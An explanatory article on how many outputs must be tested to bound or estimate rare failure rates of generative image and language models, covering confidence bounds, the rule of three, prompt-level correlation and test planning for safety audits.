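# How many outputs must be tested to estimate rare failures of generative models, and what that costs

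## What is a failure rate, and why does a rare one matter?

A generative model is a computer program, fitted to a large collection of examples, that produces new images, text, sound or video. Most work from a prompt, a short written request such as "a family at the beach". Developers and outside auditors check samples of the output for failures, which are outputs that break a rule fixed before the test. For example, an image model might produce a nude figure in response to an innocent prompt, or a language model might give working instructions for making a poison. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one output, drawn by a stated method, is a failure.

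Published failure rates for the same model can differ widely. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open image generator, Ziv and Sharif (*Haste Makes Waste?*, 2026) found that 24.3% of images were unsafe, while Xue, Wang and colleagues (*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, 2026) found that 45.7% were. Both numbers could be correct, because the two teams used different prompts and different software to label the images.

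### From prompt and seed to image

Many current image generators start from random noise. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and a random number generator, started from a value called the seed, fills a grid with random values. The model then computes how the grid should change to come closer to an image that fits the prompt, and the software adjusts the grid in that direction. FLUX Dev, another open model that Ziv and Sharif tested, repeats this step 50 times by default, while the fastest models use one to four steps. A decoder then turns the grid into pixels. A second family of generators builds the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and can make a random choice at each piece.

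Changing the seed therefore changes the picture a prompt produces, and can change whether it is acceptable. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, showed this with a harmless failure, the wrong number of objects. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model, one seed gave the right number in 14 of 16 images and another in 3 of 16. In a larger run, with 480 images for each of five seeds and every prompt asking for four objects, the share of correct images ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% depending on the seed. Some seeds tend to crowd the objects into a small area, where some go missing, while others leave more room between them. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) reports the same dependence on the seed for the later Stable Diffusion 3.0.

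A seed's weakness on one kind of scene hardly shows in an average over many varied prompts. *VisualPrompter* (2025) averaged scores over more than a thousand such prompts and found them nearly identical for five seeds on two image generators. This seems to conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, but they repeatedly asked for the same kind of scene. It is best to draw a new seed for every output, so that no single seed affects the whole count.

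Recording the seed does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce a failure. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt and seed to generate each image alone and then in a batch, as services do to keep their processors busy. In one configuration of the model SDXL, all 2,504 batched images differed from those generated alone. Another model, HiDream-O1, gave identical images in two of the three numerical formats tested. Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, though the digits on one scoreboard were correct when it was generated alone and corrupted in the batch. The team compared pixels and did not count unsafe images, so it remains unknown whether batching changes a failure rate. To let others check a particular failure, an auditor should still record the batch size, numerical format and graphics processor along with the prompt and seed.

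### What the tester must fix before counting

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, define the rate of unsafe images as

Pr[ G(y) = 1 ], with prompt t drawn from π and image y drawn from f(· | t).

Here π is the stated distribution of prompts from which the test prompts come. The model f generates an image y for each prompt t. The judge G, a person or classifier, labels each output as a failure (1) or not (0). Changing π, f or G can change the failure rate.

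The rule for what counts as a failure has to be set first, because the judge applies it. Friedrich and colleagues used a list of nine categories, from hate to disasters, and they point out that a model released under a policy against illegal content can meet that policy and still be unsafe by a broader list. A rule against nudity has to specify in advance whether nude marble statues count.

Their results also show how much the failure rate depends on the prompts. One of their models was trained only on images that a classifier had not flagged. Of the images it generated, 1.2% were unsafe on 1,000 safe prompts and 18.3% on 9,000 adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke unsafe output. The overall rate was 16.6%, mostly because they chose to make nine in ten prompts adversarial. If only one prompt in 100 had been adversarial, the same two rates would average to about 1.4%.

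"The model" has to mean one version with one set of settings. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16, the share of images that the nudity detector NudeNet flagged rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. (Their prompts were sexually explicit, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.) Safety filters around the model also affect the failure rate. The tests in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) ran with all external filters switched off. This is the right choice for studying the bare model, but the results shouldn't be used to predict what customers of a filtered service will see.

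The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. When Ziv and Sharif ran a second classifier over the same FLUX Dev images, it flagged 61.1% of them at 50 steps and 61.2% at 16. The rate was more than twice as high as with the first classifier, and the number of steps made almost no difference. In *No Safe Dose*, the four classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same set of images. Two properties describe a judge's errors against the rule: its sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. When failures are rare, the false positive rate causes more trouble, because nearly all outputs are acceptable and even a small share of them wrongly flagged can outnumber the real failures. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the rate of roughly 1% they found on safe prompts to classifier noise.

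### Four quantities under one name

Suppose an auditor has settled all this, draws 100 prompts and generates ten images from each. Twelve of the 1,000 images are failures: six from one prompt, four from another and two from a third. Several quite different numbers can be calculated from these results, and authors have called each of them, or something close to it, the failure rate.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
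|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs that fail | 12 / 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Share of prompts with at least one failure in K = 10 outputs | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt, as observed | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Expected failures per day, if a service makes a million outputs from similar prompts | 1,000,000 × 0.012 | 12,000 |

The share of all outputs that are flagged is the estimate of p. Some papers, such as *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generate one image per prompt and report the flagged share as "inappropriate probability". In that case, the first two rows of the table give the same value.

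The per-prompt failure rate rises further above the per-image rate as K, the number of images per prompt, grows, because every extra image gives a prompt another chance to fail. A per-prompt rate therefore means very little unless K is reported with it. Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with FLUX.1 Dev and found that 24.7% of images were unsafe, while 54.0% of prompts had at least one unsafe image. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Ziv and Sharif report failures in 24.3% of images and, with five images per prompt, in 52.4% of prompts. The per-image rate alone is not enough to calculate the per-prompt rate. If every prompt were equally likely to fail, a per-image rate of 24.3% would produce at least one failure in five tries for about 75% of prompts. The observed 52.4% is lower because failures are concentrated in some prompts.

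The elicitation probability is the probability that a newly sampled output for a given prompt is a failure. It is relevant when someone has found a bad prompt and keeps generating outputs from it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the term for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and they use the highest elicitation probability among a set of prompts as a measure of risk. In the example, the 60% is based on only ten images, and the auditor singled out the prompt because it did worst, so chance has probably pushed the figure up. The maximum also depends on how many prompts the auditor tries. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) noted this of its own worst-case measure, the "expected maximum inappropriateness", which is the highest share of inappropriate images to expect on any of 25 prompts. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* uses the same name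 for a different quantity, the highest classifier score to expect among 25 images.

The choice of quantity can decide which of two models looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several language models. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for the Llama model and 63.9% for the Qwen model. Judge errors also accumulate at such a large K. A judge that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were acceptable.

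### Rare in a test, daily in use

Small rates matter because of the fourth quantity, the expected number of failures, which is the number of outputs multiplied by p. If p is one in a million, a service that makes a million outputs a day will have one failure a day on average.

That is an average, and some days will pass without any. If the outputs fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one failure in a day is

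1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. A footnote in Angell and colleagues treats this chance and the expected count as roughly the same number, but the approximation only works while the expected count is far below one. Over a week the expected count is seven and the chance of at least one failure passes 99.9%. Failures that come in bursts, for instance because one bad prompt spreads among users, leave the expected count where it was and make failure-free days more common.

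The same model in a studio that makes 1,000 images a day would fail about once every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. Whether one failure in a million outputs is rare in practice depends on how many outputs the model produces. Jones and colleagues contrast language model evaluations, which use hundreds or thousands of queries, with deployments that handle billions of queries a day. At one failure per million, each billion queries would produce about a thousand failures, but a test of 1,000 outputs would have only a roughly 0.1% chance of containing even one.

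How much one failure a day matters depends on how severe the failure is. Generating a bowl with five apples instead of four is a nuisance however often it happens, but Jones and colleagues argue that for the gravest harms, even a single failure can be catastrophic.

### The binomial model and the upper confidence bound

A test sees only a sample, so its count of failures owes something to luck. The usual way to describe that luck is the binomial model. It assumes that every output fails with the same probability p and that no output's result affects another's, which is the case when the tester draws a fresh prompt and a fresh seed each time. The count then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly k failures in n outputs is

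C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs fail. The average count is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)).

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained seven models on different data and ran each on the same 1,000 safe prompts. The judge flagged 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 images. Chance could explain most of this variation, even though the highest count is three times the lowest. If all seven models shared a rate of 1%, their counts would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of ten and a standard deviation of about three, and the observed scatter is not much wider than that.

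The observed rate can fall below the true rate by chance, so an auditor who wants to state a maximum for the true rate needs a margin, which the upper confidence bound provides. The usual 95% bound is calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, gives a value above the true rate at least 95% of the time. One way to find it is to calculate how high the true rate, p, could be before the chance of seeing the observed count or a lower one dropped below 5%. For 12 flagged images in 1,000, the observed rate is 1.2% and the bound is about 1.9%. When a test finds no failures, the bound is still above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of outputs tested.

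The bound accounts only for sampling error. It does not cover mistakes by the judge or differences between the test prompts and those that users will send. It also assumes that the outputs are independent. Twelve flagged images in 1,000, each from a different prompt, justify the 1.9% bound. The auditor who generated ten images from each of 100 prompts also counted 12 in 1,000, but all 12 came from three prompts, and another sample of 100 prompts could easily have contained one such prompt, or six.

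## How many outputs are needed if failures occur independently?

A test that finds no failures is the easiest to analyse. If every output fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n outputs are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. An image model that fails on average once in 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of producing 100 images without a failure and a 37% chance of producing 1,000. The chance first drops below 5% at 2,995 images. This assumes a fresh prompt and seed for every output.

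The 95% upper confidence bound after a clean test is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is nearly exact when p is small.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It became known through medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 paper by Louis. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The results were compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending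 on the series. The rule is accurate even for small tests. At n = 20 it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

The table shows how many outputs an auditor must test without finding a failure to claim that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean outputs, 95% confidence | Clean outputs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
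| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many outputs, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more. If an auditor tested many models with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 5% of them would produce no failures in 2,995 outputs by luck. The 95% is not the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about the model before testing.

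People commonly misread a test with no failures in two ways. Some assume, as a cautious guess, that the next output would have failed, and report 1/(n + 1) as the worst-case failure rate. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, calculates that this figure is an upper bound with only 63% confidence. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that others treat 3 as an upper limit on the number of failures in a future test. The rule limits the average count, and a model with a true failure rate of 3/n would produce more than three failures in about 35% of further tests of size n.

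### The price of each failure

The same reasoning gives a bound when the test does find failures. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. For x failures in n outputs, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x.

The left side is the chance of seeing x or fewer failures. With x = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, which gives the rule of three. The solution for p is a quantile of the beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can compute as BETAINV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). As a check, Scholz gives a bound of 1.21% for 12 failures in 1,600 outputs.

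When failures are rare, the bound is close to k/n, where k depends on the number of failures. The value of k is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. A single failure in 2,995 outputs moves the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To support the original claim despite one failure, the auditor would have had to plan a test of about 4,740 outputs. Adding outputs after seeing the failure is a different procedure, with different error rates. Each additional failure raises the bound by a smaller proportion. For 12 failures k is 19.4, and for 100 it is about 118, only 18% above the number of failures.

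A two-sided interval splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper one. For comparisons of language models, *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the upper limit after a test with no failures as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is roughly 3.69/n. An auditor who reports a two-sided interval therefore needs 3,688 outputs without a failure, instead of 2,995, for an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. The one-sided bound is the natural choice when a safety claim concerns only the maximum failure rate, but readers need to know which bound the auditor reports.

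Clopper-Pearson upper bounds err on the high side. Failures come in whole numbers, so the bound can't be at or above the true rate exactly 95% of the time for every possible rate, and the method is designed to make this happen at least 95% of the time. If the true rate is below about 3/n, the bound is never too low, because even a test with no failures gives a bound of about 3/n.

### Why the textbook interval breaks down

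Introductory courses teach a simpler formula, the normal or Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many outputs roughly follows a bell curve. With few failures the distribution of counts is lopsided and stops abruptly at zero. One failure in 1,000 outputs gives a Wald interval from −0.10% to 0.30%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. With no failures, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the test had proved the model perfect.

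McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how often the Wald interval contains the true rate. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a test of 600 trials, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 45% of the time. Most of the misses occur because the test has a 55% chance of finding no failures, in which case the interval contains only zero. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, with the same number of trials, the coverage is 5.8%. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the observed data, has the same problem because it can't produce failures if none were observed.

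Statisticians disagree about which interval should replace the normal one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one Wilson proposed in 1927. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for accidents and dangerous defects and regards its excess width as a bonus.

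Scholz's argument is stronger for claims about rare failures. After a test with no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.71/n. A model whose true failure rate is just above that value has a 6.7% chance of passing the test without a failure, so the bound can be too low in 6.7% of tests rather than the nominal 5%. The difference is small, but it means the bound can understate the failure rate more often than it should. Wilson's interval performs well on average across a range of rates, which suits comparing accuracy scores, the use Bowyer and colleagues had in mind.

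A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates were plausible before the test. The test results then update this distribution. Given the prior and the results, the failure rate lies in the 95% interval with 95% probability, which is how many people wrongly read ordinary confidence intervals. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After x failures in n outputs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). If none of the outputs fail, its 95% upper limit is almost exactly 3/n.

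That agreement with the rule of three is partly a coincidence. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is also meant to assume little, but it puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 100% and gives a limit of about 1.92/n. After 3,000 clean outputs, the limit is 1 in 1,000 with the uniform prior and 0.64 in 1,000 with the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior also doesn't match what anyone believes about a commercial image generator, because it assigns a 50% chance to the model failing on more than half of its outputs.

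Winkler and colleagues conclude from such conflicts that the analyst should put real knowledge into the prior, and argue that it is better to be candid than conservative. This makes sense for a developer's internal decision, because thousands of clean outputs from the previous version are evidence about the new one, though retraining may have weakened that evidence. In a public audit, an optimistic prior could make the estimated failure rate low even when too few outputs were tested to support it. Clopper-Pearson lets readers check the claim without accepting a prior.

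### Bounding a rate and measuring it

Finding no failures in 2,995 outputs supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It doesn't show whether the rate is 1 in 2,000 or one in a billion. That is enough for many decisions, but an auditor who wants to predict the number of failures per day or track a model over time has to estimate the rate, which requires observing some failures.

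For small p, the standard deviation of the count is about √(np), so its relative error shrinks as 1/√(np). For a 95% margin of error equal to a fraction ε of the rate itself, McGrath and Burke use

n = 1.96² · (1 − p) / (ε² · p).

With ε = 0.2, a margin of 20%, the formula gives about 96/p, so the test must be large enough to produce about 96 failures, whatever the rate. This takes about 96,000 outputs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 96 million at one in a million, 32 times as many as a clean test needs to bound the rate at the same level. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples the requirement to 384 failures, while a 50% margin reduces it to about 15. McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 10% and 50%, and they found that the choice among the common confidence intervals matters much less in this range than it does for small tests. Clopper-Pearson still needs more trials than Wald, about 34,000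 against 24,000 for a 40% margin at 1 in 1,000.

An absolute margin of error makes little sense here. McGrath and Burke give the example of a 0.04-percentage-point margin, which takes six million trials if the planner knows nothing about the rate. For a true rate of 10%, the interval would be 9.96% to 10.04%, far more precise than most purposes require. For a true rate of one in a million, it would run from zero to about 400 times the true rate.

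The formula requires p, so the auditor has to guess the failure rate to plan the test that measures it. If the true rate is half the guess, the test finds about 48 failures instead of 96, and the margin grows from 20% to 28%. The auditor can base the guess on a pilot run or on results from an earlier version. Alternatively, the auditor can keep sampling until a set number of failures has appeared, which changes the analysis because the stopping point then depends on the results.

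### Will a good model pass?

The sample sizes given so far limit the risk to the public of a bad model passing the test. Developers worry instead that a good model will fail. Scholz recommends 3,000 trials to establish a limit of 1 in 1,000, and adds that the tester must then "hope for the best".

A model whose failure rate is below the limit of 1 in 1,000 will often fail a test that allows no failures in 2,995 outputs. A model that fails once in 10,000 outputs, a tenth of the limit, passes with probability 0.9999^2,995, or 74%. A model that fails 5 times in 10,000, half the limit, passes 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. The probability that a test correctly passes a model is called its power, and a zero-failure test has little power unless the model's failure rate is far below the limit.

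A larger test that tolerates some failures does better. A model with a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 passes each of the five tests in the table below at most about 5% of the time, so all five are equally strict towards it.

| Failures allowed | Outputs (rounded) | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing at 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
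| 2 | 6,290 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 16,960 | over 99.9% | 77% |

Allowing one failure instead of none requires 58% more outputs, but it lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting a model that fails once in 10,000 outputs from 26% to 8%. If good models tend to have a failure rate one-tenth of the limit, there is little reason to allow more than two or three failures. Models closer to the limit require many more outputs. To give a model with half the maximum failure rate a 90% chance of passing, the auditor must test about 25,500 outputs and allow up to 17 failures.

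A rule that allows some failures is statistically no more lenient than one that allows none, though it may look lax to outsiders, especially if each failure is serious. An auditor may still have reasons to investigate every failure, whatever the verdict. The allowance must be set before the test. An auditor who runs 2,995 outputs and decides to allow one failure only after seeing it has used a test that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes about 20% of the time.

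### Comparing two models

A model with a higher upper bound is not necessarily worse, because the bound also depends on how many outputs were tested. Suppose model A produced no failures in 300 outputs and model B produced 30 in 30,000. The bound is 1% for A and about 0.14% for B. A's bound is higher because its test was smaller. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can become incoherent, and that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, if an image audit checks 3,000 outputs for nine categories of failure and finds none, adding up nine separate bounds gives 9 in 1,000, but applying the rule once to all failures together gives 1 in 1,000.

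A sounder method is to look at how the failures divide between the two models. If both models have the same failure rate and produce equal numbers of outputs, each failure is equally likely to come from either model. Three failures would then all come from B one time in eight. Five failures would all come from a model the auditor suspected in advance one time in 32, and five is the smallest number for which this probability is below 5%. Without a prior suspicion, the auditor has to include the chance that all the failures come from the other model, and so needs six failures from one model and none from the other. Scholz extends the idea to a confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates.

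Among the seven models in Friedrich and colleagues' study, the highest count was 15 and the lowest was 5. This gap is only weak evidence that the two models' underlying rates differ, because theirs was the most extreme of 21 possible pairs. The evidence would be stronger if these had been the only two models, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

Planning a comparison takes larger numbers. Suppose one model fails at rate p and the other at half that rate, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test. The usual approximation, which adds the variances of the two estimates, requires

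(1.96 + 0.84)² · (p + p/2) / (p/2)² ≈ 47/p

outputs from each model. The 1.96 limits false alarms and the 0.84 sets the 80%. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, that means about 47,000 outputs per model, or 94,000 in all. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number if they tend to fail on the same ones. The auditor then analyses the difference on each prompt, as Bowyer and colleagues describe for paired samples.

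### A lower bound when sampling finds nothing

If no failures occur in a test, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is zero, so the test can't rule out that the model never fails. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, found a way to raise that lower end for one language model and one fixed prompt. They therefore bound the elicitation probability, which is the chance that this prompt produces a failure, and not the failure rate over a distribution of prompts.

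Their method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. All possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. A program explores the tree, starting with branches that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. When the judge labels a partial answer as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The method assumes that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because it counts only some of the harmful answers. Searching the wrong branches wastes computation but doesn't make the bound wrong. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, it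 doesn't depend on a confidence level.

The team tested three fairly small open models, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on requests for dangerous or illegal help. They ran seven combinations of model and prompt at ten settings each, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. All ten settings for one combination took about an hour on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. In 64 of the 70 settings, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. The tree search usually found one, and its lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer ranged from about 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1.3 in a million.

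These lower bounds prove that harmful answers are possible, but most are far too small to matter in practice, and the true probability may be much higher. In the six settings where ordinary sampling found failures, it was more useful than the tree search. In one of them, 10% of the sampled answers were harmful and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was 2.7%, while the tree search gave a lower bound of less than one in a quadrillion.

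Safety claims require upper bounds, and these still came from Clopper-Pearson. They were weak because there were so few tokens. In the settings with no observed failures, they ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. Under the formula for a test with no failures, a two-sided upper limit of 28.4% corresponds to 11 sampled answers, and one of 3.8% to about 95.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the judge, which in most of the experiments was a list of forbidden words, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would count as harmful. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and internal activations, which outside auditors often lack. It could in principle work for image generators that build a picture from discrete pieces, but a generator that starts from continuous random noise has no such tree to search.

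## What changes when many outputs come from the same prompt?

Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 images from the prompt "a family at the beach" and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that this prompt's elicitation probability is below 3 in 1,000. The test gives almost no information about prompts such as "a wrestling match" or "Venus in the style of Botticelli", which may produce failures far more often. For estimating the failure rate across the whole prompt distribution, the 1,000 images count as roughly one draw.

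Even a reworded prompt can have a very different failure rate from the original. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 paraphrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They then estimated the probability that each version would draw a harmful answer, using a reweighting method that needs fewer samples. For the model Phi-4, this probability was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for its worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the typical effect, but Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

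### Variation between prompts and between seeds

Let p_i be the elicitation probability of prompt i. Its average over the prompt distribution is the failure rate p. If an output scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the variance of that score splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)],

where E stands for the average over prompts. Var(p_i) measures how much prompts differ from each other. The other part measures how much the result for one prompt varies with the seed. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

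ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation ρ is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to fail and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. If one image fails, the chance that the next image from the same prompt also fails is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when failures are rare.

With N prompts and m outputs from each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

Var(p_i)/N + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(Nm) = p(1 − p)/(Nm) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

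Generating more outputs per prompt reduces only the seed part of the variance. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) derives the same split for another average over language model outputs. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which reusing prompts inflates the variance.

For 1,000 prompts with ten images each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 10,000 images carry about as much information as 2,700 images that each have their own prompt. Generating 100 images per prompt takes ten times as much computation but raises the equivalent to only about 3,260. The equivalent for 1,000 prompts can never exceed N/ρ, or 3,333 independent images, however many images the auditor adds per prompt.

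The same correction applies to the earlier example of 100 prompts with ten images each, where three prompts produced all 12 failures (six, four and two). These counts give an estimate for ρ of about 0.4 and a design effect of about 4.6. A common adjustment is to divide both the failures and the outputs by the design effect before applying Clopper-Pearson. This gives 2.6 failures in 217 outputs and raises the upper bound from 1.9% to about 3.3%. The new bound is still uncertain because the estimate of ρ depends on just three prompts.

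This inflation does not apply if the claim is only about the prompts on the test list. The variance between prompts then drops out, leaving (1 − ρ) · p(1 − p)/(Nm), which is smaller than the binomial formula gives. A developer can use this narrower margin of error to compare two versions of a model on a fixed benchmark, but not to predict how the model will behave on customers' prompts.

### When no output fails

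If all 10,000 images in the example are acceptable, the obvious correction is to multiply the rule-of-three bound by the design effect, which raises it from 3 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. But the auditor has to assume a value for ρ, because it can't be estimated from a test without failures, where every prompt has the same observed failure rate of zero.

Data on common failures are a poor guide to the value of ρ for rare ones. ρ can't exceed the highest failure probability of any prompt. If every prompt fails at most 1% of the time, ρ is at most 0.01, and ten outputs from one prompt are nearly as informative as one output from each of ten prompts. If the same overall failure rate comes from a handful of prompts that fail half the time, ρ is about 0.5.

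The required sample size depends on the whole distribution of p_i, not just on ρ, because that distribution determines the chance of a test with no failures. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ρ = 0.3 and ten images per prompt, multiplying by the design effect suggests that the auditor needs about 1,110 prompts without a failure to rule out this rate. But about 925 are enough if one prompt in 300 fails 30% of the time and the rest never fail, and about 410 are enough if three prompts in 10,000 always fail and all the others fail 7 times in 10,000. For small p, using the design effect never gives a sample size that is much too small, whatever the distribution, because by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the chance that a prompt shows at least one failure is never much below mp divided by the design effect.

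An auditor who doesn't want to assume anything about ρ can count prompts instead of images. A prompt is at least as likely to show a failure in ten images as in one, so the share of prompts that would show a failure in ten images is an upper limit on p. If 1,000 independent prompts show no failures, the bound on that share is 3 in 1,000. Testing one image per prompt would give the same bound, so the other 9,000 images don't lower it.

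### How many outputs per prompt?

If new prompts cost nothing, the best way to estimate the failure rate is to sample one output per prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to training. It compares one answer to each of many prompts with eight answers to each of an eighth as many prompts, and recommends using as many different prompts as possible.

Prompts do cost something, though, when people have to write them, check that they match real use and decide what would count as a failure. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt and c_o the cost of generating and judging one output. N prompts cost N(c_p + m · c_o). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

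(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) · (c_p + m · c_o).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number of outputs per prompt:

m = √( (c_p/c_o) · (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

Suppose a prompt costs $2, an image costs 5 cents to make and judge, and ρ is 0.3. The formula gives √(40 × 2.33), or about ten images per prompt. The table shows what a budget of $10,000 buys.

| Images per prompt | Prompts | Images | Design effect | Equivalent independent images |
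|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,878 | 4,878 | 1.0 | 4,878 |
| 5 | 4,444 | 22,222 | 2.2 | 10,101 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 3.7 | 10,811 |
| 20 | 3,333 | 66,667 | 6.7 | 9,950 |
| 100 | 1,429 | 142,857 | 30.7 | 4,653 |

Being wrong by a factor of two in either direction loses less than 10%, so a rough guess at ρ is enough for planning. If the auditor takes prompts from usage logs and each costs no more than an image, the best number of images per prompt falls to one or two.

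When the supply of prompts is limited, rewordings can become useful once every prompt has been used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of language model calls among questions, rewordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan uses all 200 available questions before spending calls on rewordings. This reallocation roughly halves the error. If each question is asked only once, with no rewordings, the estimate stops improving when the questions run out.

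### The beta-binomial model

To calculate anything beyond a variance, such as the chance that a prompt stays clean for ten images, the auditor needs a distribution for p_i. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Combined with binomial sampling, it gives the beta-binomial model, in which the probability of x failures in m outputs from one prompt is

C(m, x) · B(a + x, b + m − x) / B(a, b),

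where B is the beta function. The failure rate is p = a/(a + b) and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

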